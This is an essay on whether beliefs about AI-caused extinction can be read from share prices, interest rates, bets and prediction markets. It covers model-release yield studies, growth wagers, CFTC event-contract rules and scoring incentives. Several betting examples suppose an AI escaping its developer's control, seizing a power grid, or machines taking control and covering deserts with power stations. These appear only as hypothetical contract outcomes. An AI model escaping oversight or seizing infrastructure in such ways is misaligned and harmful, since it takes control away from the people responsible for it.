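Many people who worry about AI doom expect AI companies to become enormously valuable before anything goes wrong. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) says the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. He followed their advice to buy Nvidia shares, but not their advice to get a job at Anthropic that paid partly in shares. Some recommend large bets that the whole stock market will rise rapidly.

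Yglesias explains that people who worry about AI doom believe that AI will transform the economy and that it might then kill everyone. Only the first belief matters much for most investments, and the biggest AI enthusiasts share it. An investor who disagreed with both groups would say AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism, and he doesn't expect his explanation to satisfy Cowen.

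A short seller can be right about the crash and still lose money if shares rise first. Suppose a pessimist shorts a share at $100, it climbs to $300, and a scare then cuts the price in half. Even if the pessimist could afford the extra collateral when the price reached $300, they lose $50 when they buy the share back for $150. A put that gives the right to sell at $80 would also be worthless. Buying new puts every year, as Cowen suggests, reduces this problem because the pessimist can choose a higher selling price as shares rise.

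*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) models an investor who can buy bonds, AI shares and other shares. A higher chance of doom leads the investor to spend more now, but doesn't change how they divide the rest among these assets, as long as each kind of share's average return and risk stay the same over time. Expecting doom wouldn't justify a short position unless the investor was also pessimistic about share returns.

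### Investing as if the world will survive

The investor Peter Thiel argued in *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, a 2008 essay in the journal Policy Review, that investors have little reason to take account of the apocalypse. Foresight Institute published excerpts in *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization*. Thiel counts any future in which capitalism fails as an apocalypse, including wars and political collapses that many people survive. Investors who prepare for an apocalypse miss good opportunities if it doesn't happen and end up with nothing if it does. Those who keep predicting one also tend to lose their money while markets rise, which leaves them with little to bet.

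Thiel suggests that investors ask what would have to happen for the world to avoid catastrophe, and invest in whatever would do well in that case. This gives some pessimists a reason to short AI companies even if nobody else ever becomes worried.

Suppose a share in an AI company will be worth $200 if the world survives without halting AI development, $20 if governments halt it, and nothing after doom. A pessimist believes that if the world survives, there is an 80% chance that a halt saved it. An optimist puts that chance at 5%. If the world survives, the share has an expected value of $56 to the pessimist and $191 to the optimist, so the pessimist could short it to the optimist at any price in between, and both would expect to gain. Their bet would be on a halt rather than on doom. Another pessimist might want to buy the same share, because they think survival depends on AI companies learning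 to control their systems.

Thiel also gives an example of how ignoring doom can raise prices. A business has a one in ten chance of being worth $100 a share, and otherwise civilisation fails. The share ought to cost $10, but Thiel thinks investors might pay up to $100, because it will be worth that in every future where they are still around.

Whether $10 or $100 is the better figure depends on what else the investor could do with the money. If every other investment would also be worthless after the catastrophe, the investor can ignore the catastrophe when choosing between investments, and should value the share at $100. But an investor who could spend the money today should pay only $10, ignoring interest. Thiel's higher price therefore requires people to keep investing when they would do better to spend. If many of them spent instead, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates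 to attract savings. Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, passes on Yglesias's remark that bond interest rates would "go to the moon" if people expected either ruin or soaring share prices.

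## Doom and interest rates

If people who fear doom save less and thereby push up interest rates, those rates could show how much savers fear doom, even if nobody bets on it.

### How much extinction risk adds to the rate

Someone who saves a dollar gives up a benefit today for a benefit next year. Economists describe the point where the two balance with the consumption Euler equation. With a yearly extinction risk m, it is

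1 = β(1 − m)(1 + r) × E[u′(C<sub>t+1</sub>) / u′(C<sub>t</sub>)].

Here r is the real interest rate, C<sub>t</sub> is consumption in year t, and u′(C) is the marginal utility of consumption. β is the weight an impatient person gives to next year's benefits, and E is an average over possible outcomes if the world survives. A saved dollar grows to 1 + r dollars, but its owner can use the money only with probability 1 − m.

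If each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit and consumption grows at a known rate g, this simplifies to

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g) / (1 − m),

where ρ is the yearly rate of impatience. The table sets ρ and g at 1% each.

| Yearly extinction risk | Chance of extinction within ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 40% | 7.4% |

A 1% yearly risk of doom, which is close to Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. A 5% yearly risk adds about 5.4 points.

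These figures assume that society can't move consumption from the future to the present. In practice, people could build fewer factories and consume more now. Consumption would then grow more slowly, which would offset part of the increase at first.

The effect of doom on interest rates also depends on when people expect it. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it until it is repaid. If people saw a 40% chance of doom, all of it between ten and twenty years from now, the yield on a ten-year bond would stay at 2%, while the yield on a twenty-year bond would rise by about 2.6 percentage points.

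### The argument that investors don't expect doom soon

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out that very fast growth would also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real rate in their simplest example would be 31%. A low rate therefore suggests that investors expect neither doom nor very fast growth, but a high rate wouldn't show which of the two they expected.

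In theory, extinction risk has a more reliable effect on interest rates than growth does. It would raise rates even if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products kept extra money as useful as before. Growth might not raise rates in either case.

There is better evidence that interest rates rise with expected growth. Chow and colleagues compared interest rates with professional growth forecasts in many countries. When forecasters expected one more percentage point of yearly growth over the next decade, the real yield on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 percentage points higher. In a larger sample, where the researchers had to estimate real rates from ordinary bonds, the difference was only 0.2 points. Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates, and sometimes only 1%.

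Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals for their evidence on mortality. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Evidence about dangers to everyone is thinner. In 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where they thought nuclear war was more likely. The 2023 draft describes American studies as finding the opposite, but it probably has one of them backwards, since Russett and Slemrod's paper is called *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

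Chow and colleagues concluded in their original January 2023 post that, because long-term rates were low, either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper as making the same case that growth and extinction risk both raise rates. That version also discusses how uncertainty could lower them.

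Real rates have risen since 2023. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the US at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He still thought it far too low for investors to be expecting an AI-driven transformation soon. But he claimed to rule out only the most extreme scenarios and said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth.

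The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. If fear of doom explained the whole rise, investors' estimate of the chance of doom within ten years would have risen by about 12 percentage points.

The recent rise in bond yields has more ordinary explanations than fear of AI doom. Robertson points to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it raises expectations of growth. They consider inflation and government deficits more important.

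Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, also blames deficits for high long-term yields. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, those yields hardly moved, although they should have fallen if AI spending had been keeping them up.

### What happened when new models came out

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi looked for changes in investors' beliefs around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If each release had made investors expect either faster growth or a higher chance of doom, and nothing else had changed, yields should have risen.

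Instead, yields on some US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model's release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be chance by comparing the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that a change this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. The probability was 13% for a window of 30 days, which is weak evidence.

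They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on the forecasting site Metaculus. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 that looked like faster progress, where the figures were 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. The result stayed statistically significant when any single release was removed, but not when certain pairs or trios were.

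Andrews and Farboodi used a model with one typical household to translate the fall into beliefs. In that model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of each. An extreme outcome is one that leaves investors with no use for a bond's payments, because they are dead or everyone already has all they want.

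Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 percentage points. For investors' estimate of the chance of doom to fall that far, it must have started at no less than 2.93% a year, or about 60% over thirty years. It is hard to believe that investors started with such a high estimate and then became less worried with each new model.

Another test is evidence that investors' lower estimates of the chance of doom don't fully explain the fall. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds that pay on the same date are both worthless after doom, so the chance of doom cancels out of the ratio of their prices, as it does in a bet settled on a single date. But the ratio changed around the releases, most clearly for bonds with the longest terms, so investors must have changed their minds about something besides doom, perhaps inflation.

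Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show what kind of transformation they expect. They mention a study by Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Downloadable models might raise yields by spreading the gains from AI more widely or by making people more afraid.

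### Why the same yield fits different beliefs

Today's yield is consistent with many different estimates of doom, even for savers who follow the Euler equation exactly. Suppose again that each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit and that impatience is 1% a year. The table shows the return various people would need before they would save a little more for ten years.

| Consumption in ten years, if the world survives | Chance of doom within ten years | Real yearly return needed |
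|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 0% | 2.9% |
| Unchanged | 17% | 2.9% |
| 20% lower | 33% | 2.9% |
| Equally likely to double or halve | 33% | 2.9% |
| 20% higher | 33% | 7.1% |

The first four people would all accept roughly the current ten-year yield. The third fears doom but also expects to be poorer if it doesn't happen, perhaps because AI will have taken their job. These two fears have opposite effects on the return they need.

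The fourth person expects to consume 25% more on average, but wants savings in case their consumption halves, which economists call precautionary saving. An extra dollar is worth so much more in the bad case that the uncertainty has the same effect on their desire to save as a certain 20% fall in consumption.

Fear of doom raises yields, but a catastrophe that people survive can lower them, as long as bonds still pay. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes a day in October when worries about AI and growth helped push the ten-year US yield down by 0.09 percentage points, even though inflation had come in higher than expected. Someone using that day's yields to measure fear of doom would have wrongly concluded that people had become less afraid of AI.

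#### When savers don't share in the growth

AI could also make the economy grow while leaving many savers worse off. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which households differ in what they own. According to his 2026 summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.

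Andrews and Farboodi explain how this can happen. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. If the people whose saving determines bond yields mostly live on wages, they may expect to consume less even as the whole economy consumes more. They will then accept a low return, as the third person in the table would without the risk of doom.

Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), had the opposite result. In that model, each household's share of automated labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, and expecting to compete for that share raises interest rates substantially beforehand. Both models are of the same technology, but the effect on interest rates changes sign because they differ in what households own and how they will share the gains.

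Economists have proposed other reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. Ricardo Caballero suggests that the gains go to rich people, who save much of them and so increase the supply of savings. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would make US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default changed little around the model releases, which is some evidence against their explanation.

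#### AI shares as insurance

People who fear losing their income to AI can also buy shares in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models such purchases as insurance. In its main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so that household consumes 25% less. AI companies pay out more after the leap, when the household most needs money. If such a leap has a 1% chance each year, AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends.

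Extinction risk shrinks this premium, because the insurance is useful only if people survive the leap. The more likely a leap is to kill everyone, the less investors will pay for the insurance. High prices for AI shares could therefore reflect investors' fear that AI will leave them poor, but not fear that it will kill everyone.

AI agents wrote everything in the paper except Chen's preface, which lists errors in their work. One proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is correct only if the model leaves out extinction risk. Chen attributes this mistake to his own instructions. He also says the model should treat consumption after extinction as undefined rather than zero. Neither error invalidates the result about the premium, which follows because dead investors collect no dividends.

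### Whose beliefs affect the yield

Many bondholders would keep their bonds even if they became convinced of doom. Pension funds need them to pay future pensions, insurers hold them to cover claims, and banks hold them partly to satisfy regulators. A pension trustee who privately expects the world to end can't hand the members' money out early for them to spend.

Some people who expect doom still save for the futures in which they survive, so they keep their bonds. As Yudkowsky argues, even a professional trader who knew the date of doom would have little to gain from trading on it.

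Interest rates could rise without such trades if enough people spent their savings or borrowed. How much pessimists can raise rates depends on whether they have savings to spend or can borrow. Suppose each person's income is the same today and in ten years, no one starts with savings, and people can move spending between the two dates only by borrowing or lending. Optimists, who give doom a 2% chance, earn nine-tenths of total income, and pessimists, who give it a 40% chance, earn the rest. Both groups discount future benefits at a rate of 1% out of impatience, and each doubling of spending brings them the same benefit.

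| Who takes part | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Optimists only | 1.2% |
| Both, and pessimists can borrow freely | 1.7% |
| Both, but pessimists can't borrow | 1.2% |
| Pessimists only | 6.3% |

When pessimists can borrow, they compete for the optimists' savings and raise the interest rate by about half a percentage point. If they can't borrow and have nothing to sell, they don't affect the rate, which would stay at 1.2% even if they were 99% sure of doom. Pessimists who own bonds can push the rate up by selling them, but only until they have none left.

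The low yields of 2023 were therefore evidence against the idea that people with plenty of savings both feared doom soon and expected to prosper if it never came. They were much weaker evidence about pessimists with little to sell and no way to borrow. Colbourn couldn't get a bank loan, and in his bets with Grilo and Caplan he promised a return of about 20% a year after inflation. That is roughly seven times the current ten-year real yield. The risk of default and his hopes for his investments may explain part of the difference, but bond prices would not have shown that anyone was willing to pay so much.

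## Bets on measurable events before any catastrophe

Colbourn could borrow only from people who trusted him to repay. A pessimist can instead bet on something that will be settled before any catastrophe, such as whether an AI passes a test of dangerous abilities, how many people AI kills, how fast the economy grows or whether a law passes. Such an event is a proxy event for doom if its probability depends on how likely doom is.

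### How a disagreement about doom carries over

Suppose a pessimist gives doom by 2040 a 40% chance and an optimist gives it 2%. They consider a contract that pays one dollar if an AI escapes its developer's control by 2030. Both think an escape has a 60% chance if doom is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. Their overall probabilities of an escape are then:

- Pessimist: 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 30% = 42%
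- Optimist: 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 30% = 30.6%

If money keeps its value, both expect to gain at any price between 30.6 and 42 cents. Their probabilities of doom differ by 38 points, but their probabilities of an escape differ by only 11.4, because an escape is 30 points more likely with doom than without it, and 0.30 × 38 = 11.4. If an escape were equally likely either way, they would agree on its probability and have no reason to bet on it.

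The result would do little to resolve the disagreement. After an escape, the pessimist's probability of doom would rise to 57% and the optimist's to 3.9%. An onlooker who had thought them equally likely to be right would give the pessimist a 58% chance of being right. Even the best forecasting question in the 2023 project would have narrowed the gap by only about 5%.

The contract's price is also a poor guide to what traders think about doom. A price of 36 cents implies a 20% chance of doom if all traders put the chance of an escape at 60% with doom and 30% without it. If they put the chance without doom at 35% instead, the same price implies a 4% chance of doom.

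### When the trade disappears

So far we have assumed that the winner could make full use of the money even if doom followed. If winnings are instead worth something only if doom never comes, both sides can ignore the cases in which it does, as they can with any contract settled on a single date. They agree that an escape has a 30% chance in the remaining cases, so both value the contract at 30 cents and have no reason to trade.

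The trade becomes possible again if the winner has time to spend the money between the escape and doom. The table shows how the range of acceptable prices depends on how much a dollar is worth when doom follows the escape, compared with when it doesn't.

| Value of a dollar if doom follows | Most the pessimist would pay | Least the optimist would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Full value | 42.0 cents | 30.6 cents |
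| Half | 37.5 cents | 30.3 cents |
| A tenth | 31.9 cents | 30.1 cents |
| Nothing | 30.0 cents | 30.0 cents |

A good proxy event is hard to find because it must be strong evidence of doom and still leave the winner time to spend the money. An AI seizing a country's power grid would be much stronger evidence than a failed safety test, but it might leave the winner only days.

People may also bet on an event because they disagree about it for reasons other than doom. According to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Suppose both thought that half of such explosions would kill everyone before anyone could collect, and that nothing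 else would cause doom. Excluding the cases that end in doom, a 50% chance becomes 33% and a 20% chance becomes 11%. They could bet at any price between 11% and 33%, but they would be betting on how soon such AI arrives, because in this example they agree about how dangerous it is.

### Betting on laws that might prevent doom

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen proposed that pessimists bet that protective policies will be adopted, such as a US moratorium on data centres, an agreement between the US and China on advanced AI, or a federal AI safety law. A pessimist who bets $100 on a moratorium collects a larger sum if it passes, when they expect to live long enough to enjoy the money, and loses the $100 if it fails, when they expect to die sooner anyway.

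Suppose the pessimist and the optimist both give a treaty a 20% chance of passing and think it would prevent doom. Without a treaty, the pessimist gives doom a 50% chance and the optimist 2.5%, so their overall probabilities of doom are again 40% and 2%. The contract costs 25 cents and pays a dollar if the treaty passes.

| | Treaty | No treaty, no doom | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's probabilities | 20% | 40% | 40% |
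| Optimist's probabilities | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| Buyer's usable gain | +75 cents | −25 cents | 0 |

The pessimist expects to gain 5 cents from buying, and the optimist expects to gain 4.5 cents from selling. Any price between 20.4 and 33.3 cents would suit both, even though nobody can use money after doom.

The treaty bet works, unlike the escape bet, because the two sides disagree about what a surviving world would look like. The pessimist thinks a surviving world has a one in three chance of having a treaty, and the optimist thinks the chance is about one in five. Thiel's advice to invest in whatever would do well if the world avoids catastrophe rests on the same reasoning.

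Lermen points out that the pessimist doesn't need an optimist about doom to bet against. Anyone who trades on the treaty's plain 20% chance will sell for a little over 20 cents. But as with puts, doom cancels the loss only if the pessimist would otherwise have saved the money, so paying more than 20 cents makes sense only with money they would have saved.

#### Objections to the proposal

If pessimists bid the price of the treaty contract up to 30 cents, a newspaper might report that traders see a 30% chance of a treaty even though every trader thinks the chance is 20%. The more people follow Lermen's advice, the less each of them can gain and the less informative the price is about the treaty.

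Money may also matter less in good outcomes. One commenter suggested that money would matter little if excellent policies passed, because humanity would be safe, or if nothing came close to passing, because humanity would be doomed. It would matter most in between, when there was still work to do. Lermen replied that he meant money for the bettor's own use, whereas the commenter meant money for reducing the risk. Another commenter noted that a pause might give researchers time to build a superintelligence that served everyone, after which only a few prestige goods would be scarce. If a dollar were worth half as much after a treaty as in a world that survived without one, the pessimist would pay only 20 cents and would have no advantage over an ordinary trader.

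Someone else objected that betting $100 on a moratorium puts a $100 bounty on blocking it, since whoever takes the other side collects if it fails. A bounty of that size wouldn't change much, because a company with billions invested in data centres already has far stronger reasons to fight a moratorium. The same person's other objection, that the pessimist can't give the $100 to the campaign for the moratorium while it is tied up in the bet, is harder to answer.

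### What actual bets would reveal

Several people have bet on whether AI will transform the world, mostly through bets on economic growth. The break-even chance is the probability at which the first-named side expects neither to gain nor to lose, assuming money is worth the same to them in every outcome.

| Bettors | The first-named side wins if | Stakes | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person rises 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
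| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
| Barnett against Sanders | World output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30% in a single year, by 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000, in fund shares | 20% |
| Hanson against Fox | The AI that first overtakes humanity is based on copies of human brains | $3,000 each, in fund shares | 50% |

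The economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed the main terms of the US growth wager on X in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* measures growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and it includes only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. By November the wager had attracted more people. According to the economist Arnold Kling's account, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), Moll stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is on MacAskill's side and Hanson supports Moll's.

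Tabarrok, who called bets a tax on bullshit, doesn't think either side is bluffing, and he sides with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). But the two sides disagree about economics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its abilities is already happening. They expect it to affect growth only after long lags, and consider 4–5% a year a reasonable forecast for the next 10–15 years. Moll could hold these views whatever probability he gives to doom.

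A strong belief in doom could even be a reason to bet against fast growth. In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he thought it less likely than Christiano did that the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth, putting the chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045 at more than 25%. Under his terms, Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked near. Yudkowsky, who expects doom, and LeCun, who expects gradual progress, might therefore both take Moll's side. Amodei, who gives a 25% chance that things go really badly, might take the other side, since he has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year.

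MacAskill's odds are also weaker evidence of his beliefs than they look, because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. If he thought a dollar for such a charity would do twice as much good during an AI boom as a dollar of his own would do otherwise, he should accept the bet whenever he put the probability of fast growth above 11%, rather than 20%.

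Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for better or worse. Someone who gave a boom a 16% chance and a collapse 2% would take Karnofsky's side of the bet, as would someone who reversed those chances. The bet is void if either man dies, so it would pay nothing if humanity went extinct.

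An economic boom might not be good news. Caplan has promised to count goods that AI systems make in outer space for their own purposes, even if humans get none of them. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders count world energy use as well as output. If machines took control and covered the deserts with power stations, Barnett would win, but Growiec and Prettner would call that outcome doom.

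Hanson's bet with Joshua Fox, set out in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, is about what kind of AI will dominate, not whether it will be dangerous. The bet is void if its terms make little sense when it is due to settle, for example because nobody can say which devices control which others. A void bet pays nothing, so each man can ignore the chance of such a future.

### Wording, judging and waiting

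The easiest events to judge often have little to do with doom. The US growth wager relies on official statistics, and if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate. An AI escaping its developer's control is closer to what pessimists fear, but it is harder to judge because the developer could call the same incident a software fault. Karnofsky's solution was to trust his opponent, Caplan, to judge their bet.

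Deaths seem easier to count, but someone has to decide which ones AI caused. A low threshold can also make the bet a poor test of doom. One commenter on Lermen's proposal offered to bet that AI will kill more than 0.001 people per 100,000 by 2050. That is about 80 people worldwide at today's population, and a few accidents could kill that many without making doom any more likely.

Long waits can also make a bet unattractive. In the escape example, the pessimist expects to collect 42 cents per contract and the optimist 69.4 cents, so together they expect $1.114 for each dollar they lock up. A dollar in savings that earned 3% a year after inflation would grow past that in less than four years, so no price would suit both sides of a longer bet unless the exchange paid interest on the stakes. A direct bet on doom, if its winnings could be spent, could last almost eleven years, because the expected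 payouts would add up to $1.38.

Barnett and Sanders, the bettors in the US growth wager, avoid this cost by not locking up any money. Like Hanson and Fox, they promised to pay whatever their stakes would have grown to in a fund that tracks the US stock market, so neither gives up the market return by waiting. If the fund earned 5% a year after inflation, Barnett's $1,000 would be worth about $2,600 by 2043.

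### What US exchanges can list

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US exchanges that list contracts on events. It approved a rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule covers contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything illegal under state or federal law.

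The rule doesn't ban all such contracts. But EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC expects to find, "in the overwhelming majority of cases", that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest. A review must begin within 10 days of listing and normally lasts 90 days. If the CFTC issues no order by the end of the review, the contract can stay on the exchange.

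The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. The existing 2011 rule says exchanges shall not list contracts on the same five activities. In its June proposal for the new rule, the CFTC (2026) says it has always treated the 2011 wording as a reason to review contracts case by case, because the law requires a finding that a contract is against the public interest.

Deaths aren't on the list, so a contract on how many people AI kills isn't automatically covered, but it could easily become so. Under the June proposal, a neutrally worded contract counted as involving terrorism, war or assassination if any of these could bring about its outcome, unless its terms excluded them, according to the law firm Proskauer's *cftc proposes new framework for event contracts*. If the CFTC applies the final rule in the same way, an exchange would probably have to exclude deaths from AI-guided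 weapons and from diseases that terrorists designed with AI. The remaining contract would be a poor proxy for doom for someone who fears those dangers most. An AI that breaks into other computers could raise a separate problem, since hacking is illegal.

Lermen's bets on protective policies should be easier to list. According to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*, the CFTC classed a contract on whether the Islamic State would kill more than ten civilians in Baghdad as involving terrorism, and contrasted it with a contract on better airport screening. A contract on a data-centre moratorium is more like the one on airport screening.

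The CFTC will also consider whether traders could misuse confidential information. This matters for contracts on what AI can do, because laboratory staff see test results first. The CFTC dealt with a similar problem in 2010, when it approved contracts on films' box office revenue. The exchange's rules barred trading by studio employees who compiled the figures. Congress outlawed the contracts a month later, before anyone had traded them.

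Some people object to disaster contracts because the contracts could reward someone for causing a disaster. A commenter on Hanson and Fox's bet noted that gamblers already bribe and injure athletes. Another replied that terrorists could already make money by buying oil futures and blowing up a pipeline, but don't seem to do so. The CFTC's rule applies to contracts on exchanges, so it doesn't stop private wagers like Moll and MacAskill's, though other laws might.

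## What crowd estimates of extinction risk can show

Many people who will never bet on doom will read a probability of it on a website. Some of these figures come from prediction markets, where people trade shares in future events. When a share that pays a dollar if a bridge opens on time costs 40 cents, readers infer that the crowd gives the bridge a 40% chance of opening on time. Other figures are averages of forecasts made without betting. Both kinds can be good guides to bridges and elections, but for extinction they can be far from what the people who produced them believe.

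### How a price normally comes to reflect beliefs

Suppose the bridge share costs 20 cents, and an engineer knows that the work is nearly finished.

1. The engineer buys shares, and the price rises.
2. At the end of the month, everyone can see that the bridge is open.
3. The exchange pays the engineer, who can spend the money or bet it on something else.
4. The people who sold too cheaply have less to bet next time, so better-informed traders have more influence on later prices.

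The engineer buys only because they expect everyone to see the result and the exchange to pay. If humanity goes extinct, neither will happen, so someone who knows doom is coming has no reason to buy a share and hold it until the deadline.

### A share that can pay only if the world survives

A prediction market on doom would have two kinds of share. A "yes" share pays a dollar if AI kills everyone by the deadline, and a "no" share pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together, one share of each kind always pays a dollar, so their prices add up to about a dollar, and the market displays the "yes" price as the probability of doom.

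Suppose the deadline is three and a half years away, savings earn 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest on stakes. A saver can buy a "no" share at price P or leave the money in savings.

- If the world survives, the share pays $1, while P in savings would have grown to P × 1.04<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 1.147P.
- If the world ends, the share and the savings are both worthless.

The share is the better choice only if P is below 1/1.147, or about 87 cents. The buyer's probability of doom doesn't affect this threshold, so LeCun and Yampolskiy would both stop moving savings into "no" shares at 87 cents. The "yes" share then costs 13 cents, and the site displays a 13% chance of doom.

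Somebody has to own the "yes" shares, though, and nobody can profit by holding one to the end. The owners might be people who want to make a point or hope to resell, or the exchange might run a trading program at its own expense so that there is always a price. If these owners want more "yes" shares than the "no" buyers will match, the displayed probability can rise above 13%. It shouldn't stay below 13%, because "no" shares would then earn less than savings.

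The table shows the lowest probability of doom that such a market would display, whatever its traders believed, if savings earn 4%.

| Time until the deadline | Stakes earn nothing | Stakes earn 3% | Stakes earn 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 years (the end of 2100) | 95% | 51% | 0% |
| 3.5 years | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| 1 year | 4% | 1% | 0% |

If stakes earn as much interest as savings, a "no" share is worth buying at any price below a dollar. Buyers will then push the displayed probability towards zero, even if they all expect to die. If stakes earn nothing, the displayed probability falls from 13% to 4% in two and a half years only because the deadline gets closer. A newspaper could easily report this fall as growing confidence in AI safety.

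People on Manifold bet with play money, and those who buy a "no" share give up whatever else they could win with the same points. Nobody knows what that return is, so readers can't work out how much of the displayed probability it explains.

### Scores that count only if the forecaster survives

Metaculus and similar sites ask people for probabilities and score those forecasts later. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives doom a 20% chance would score 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

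| | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if doom happens | 0.64 | 1 |
| Penalty if it doesn't | 0.04 | 0 |
| Expected penalty, if both count | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Expected penalty, if only survival counts | 0.032 | 0 |

Forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs when the score matters to them under both outcomes. If it matters only if they survive, their best forecast of extinction is zero, even if they think extinction is 99% likely. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024) gives an everyday example. A manager asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and will pay for the answer after the quarter ends. An adviser who cares only about the fee should say zero, because the firm won't pay it if it goes bankrupt.

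This problem arises because extinction prevents scoring when the answer is yes. A low chance of being scored wouldn't cause it by itself. As Lehmann notes, people should still answer honestly if the organiser will check only a few of their answers, as long as the choice of which to check doesn't depend on what the answers turn out to be.

A catastrophe with many survivors distorts the incentive much less. If the forecaster who puts the risk at 20% has a 90% chance of surviving the catastrophe and still caring about the score, their best forecast is 18.4%. If that chance is 10%, their best forecast is 2.4%. The formula is the same as for the price of a doom contract, with the chance of surviving and caring replacing the value of a dollar.

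Probably few forecasters calculate like this. The main Metaculus question on extinction closes in January 2100, by which time most of today's users will have died of ordinary causes. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, told users that it wouldn't score their answers to *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022). People can answer such questions honestly without losing anything, but they have nothing to gain by thinking hard first.

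### Why survival makes optimists richer

Market selection is economists' term for the idea that people who predict well get richer and so have more influence on prices. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if people can trade on every possible event and are equally patient, the wealth ends up with those who predict accurately, whatever their attitudes to risk.

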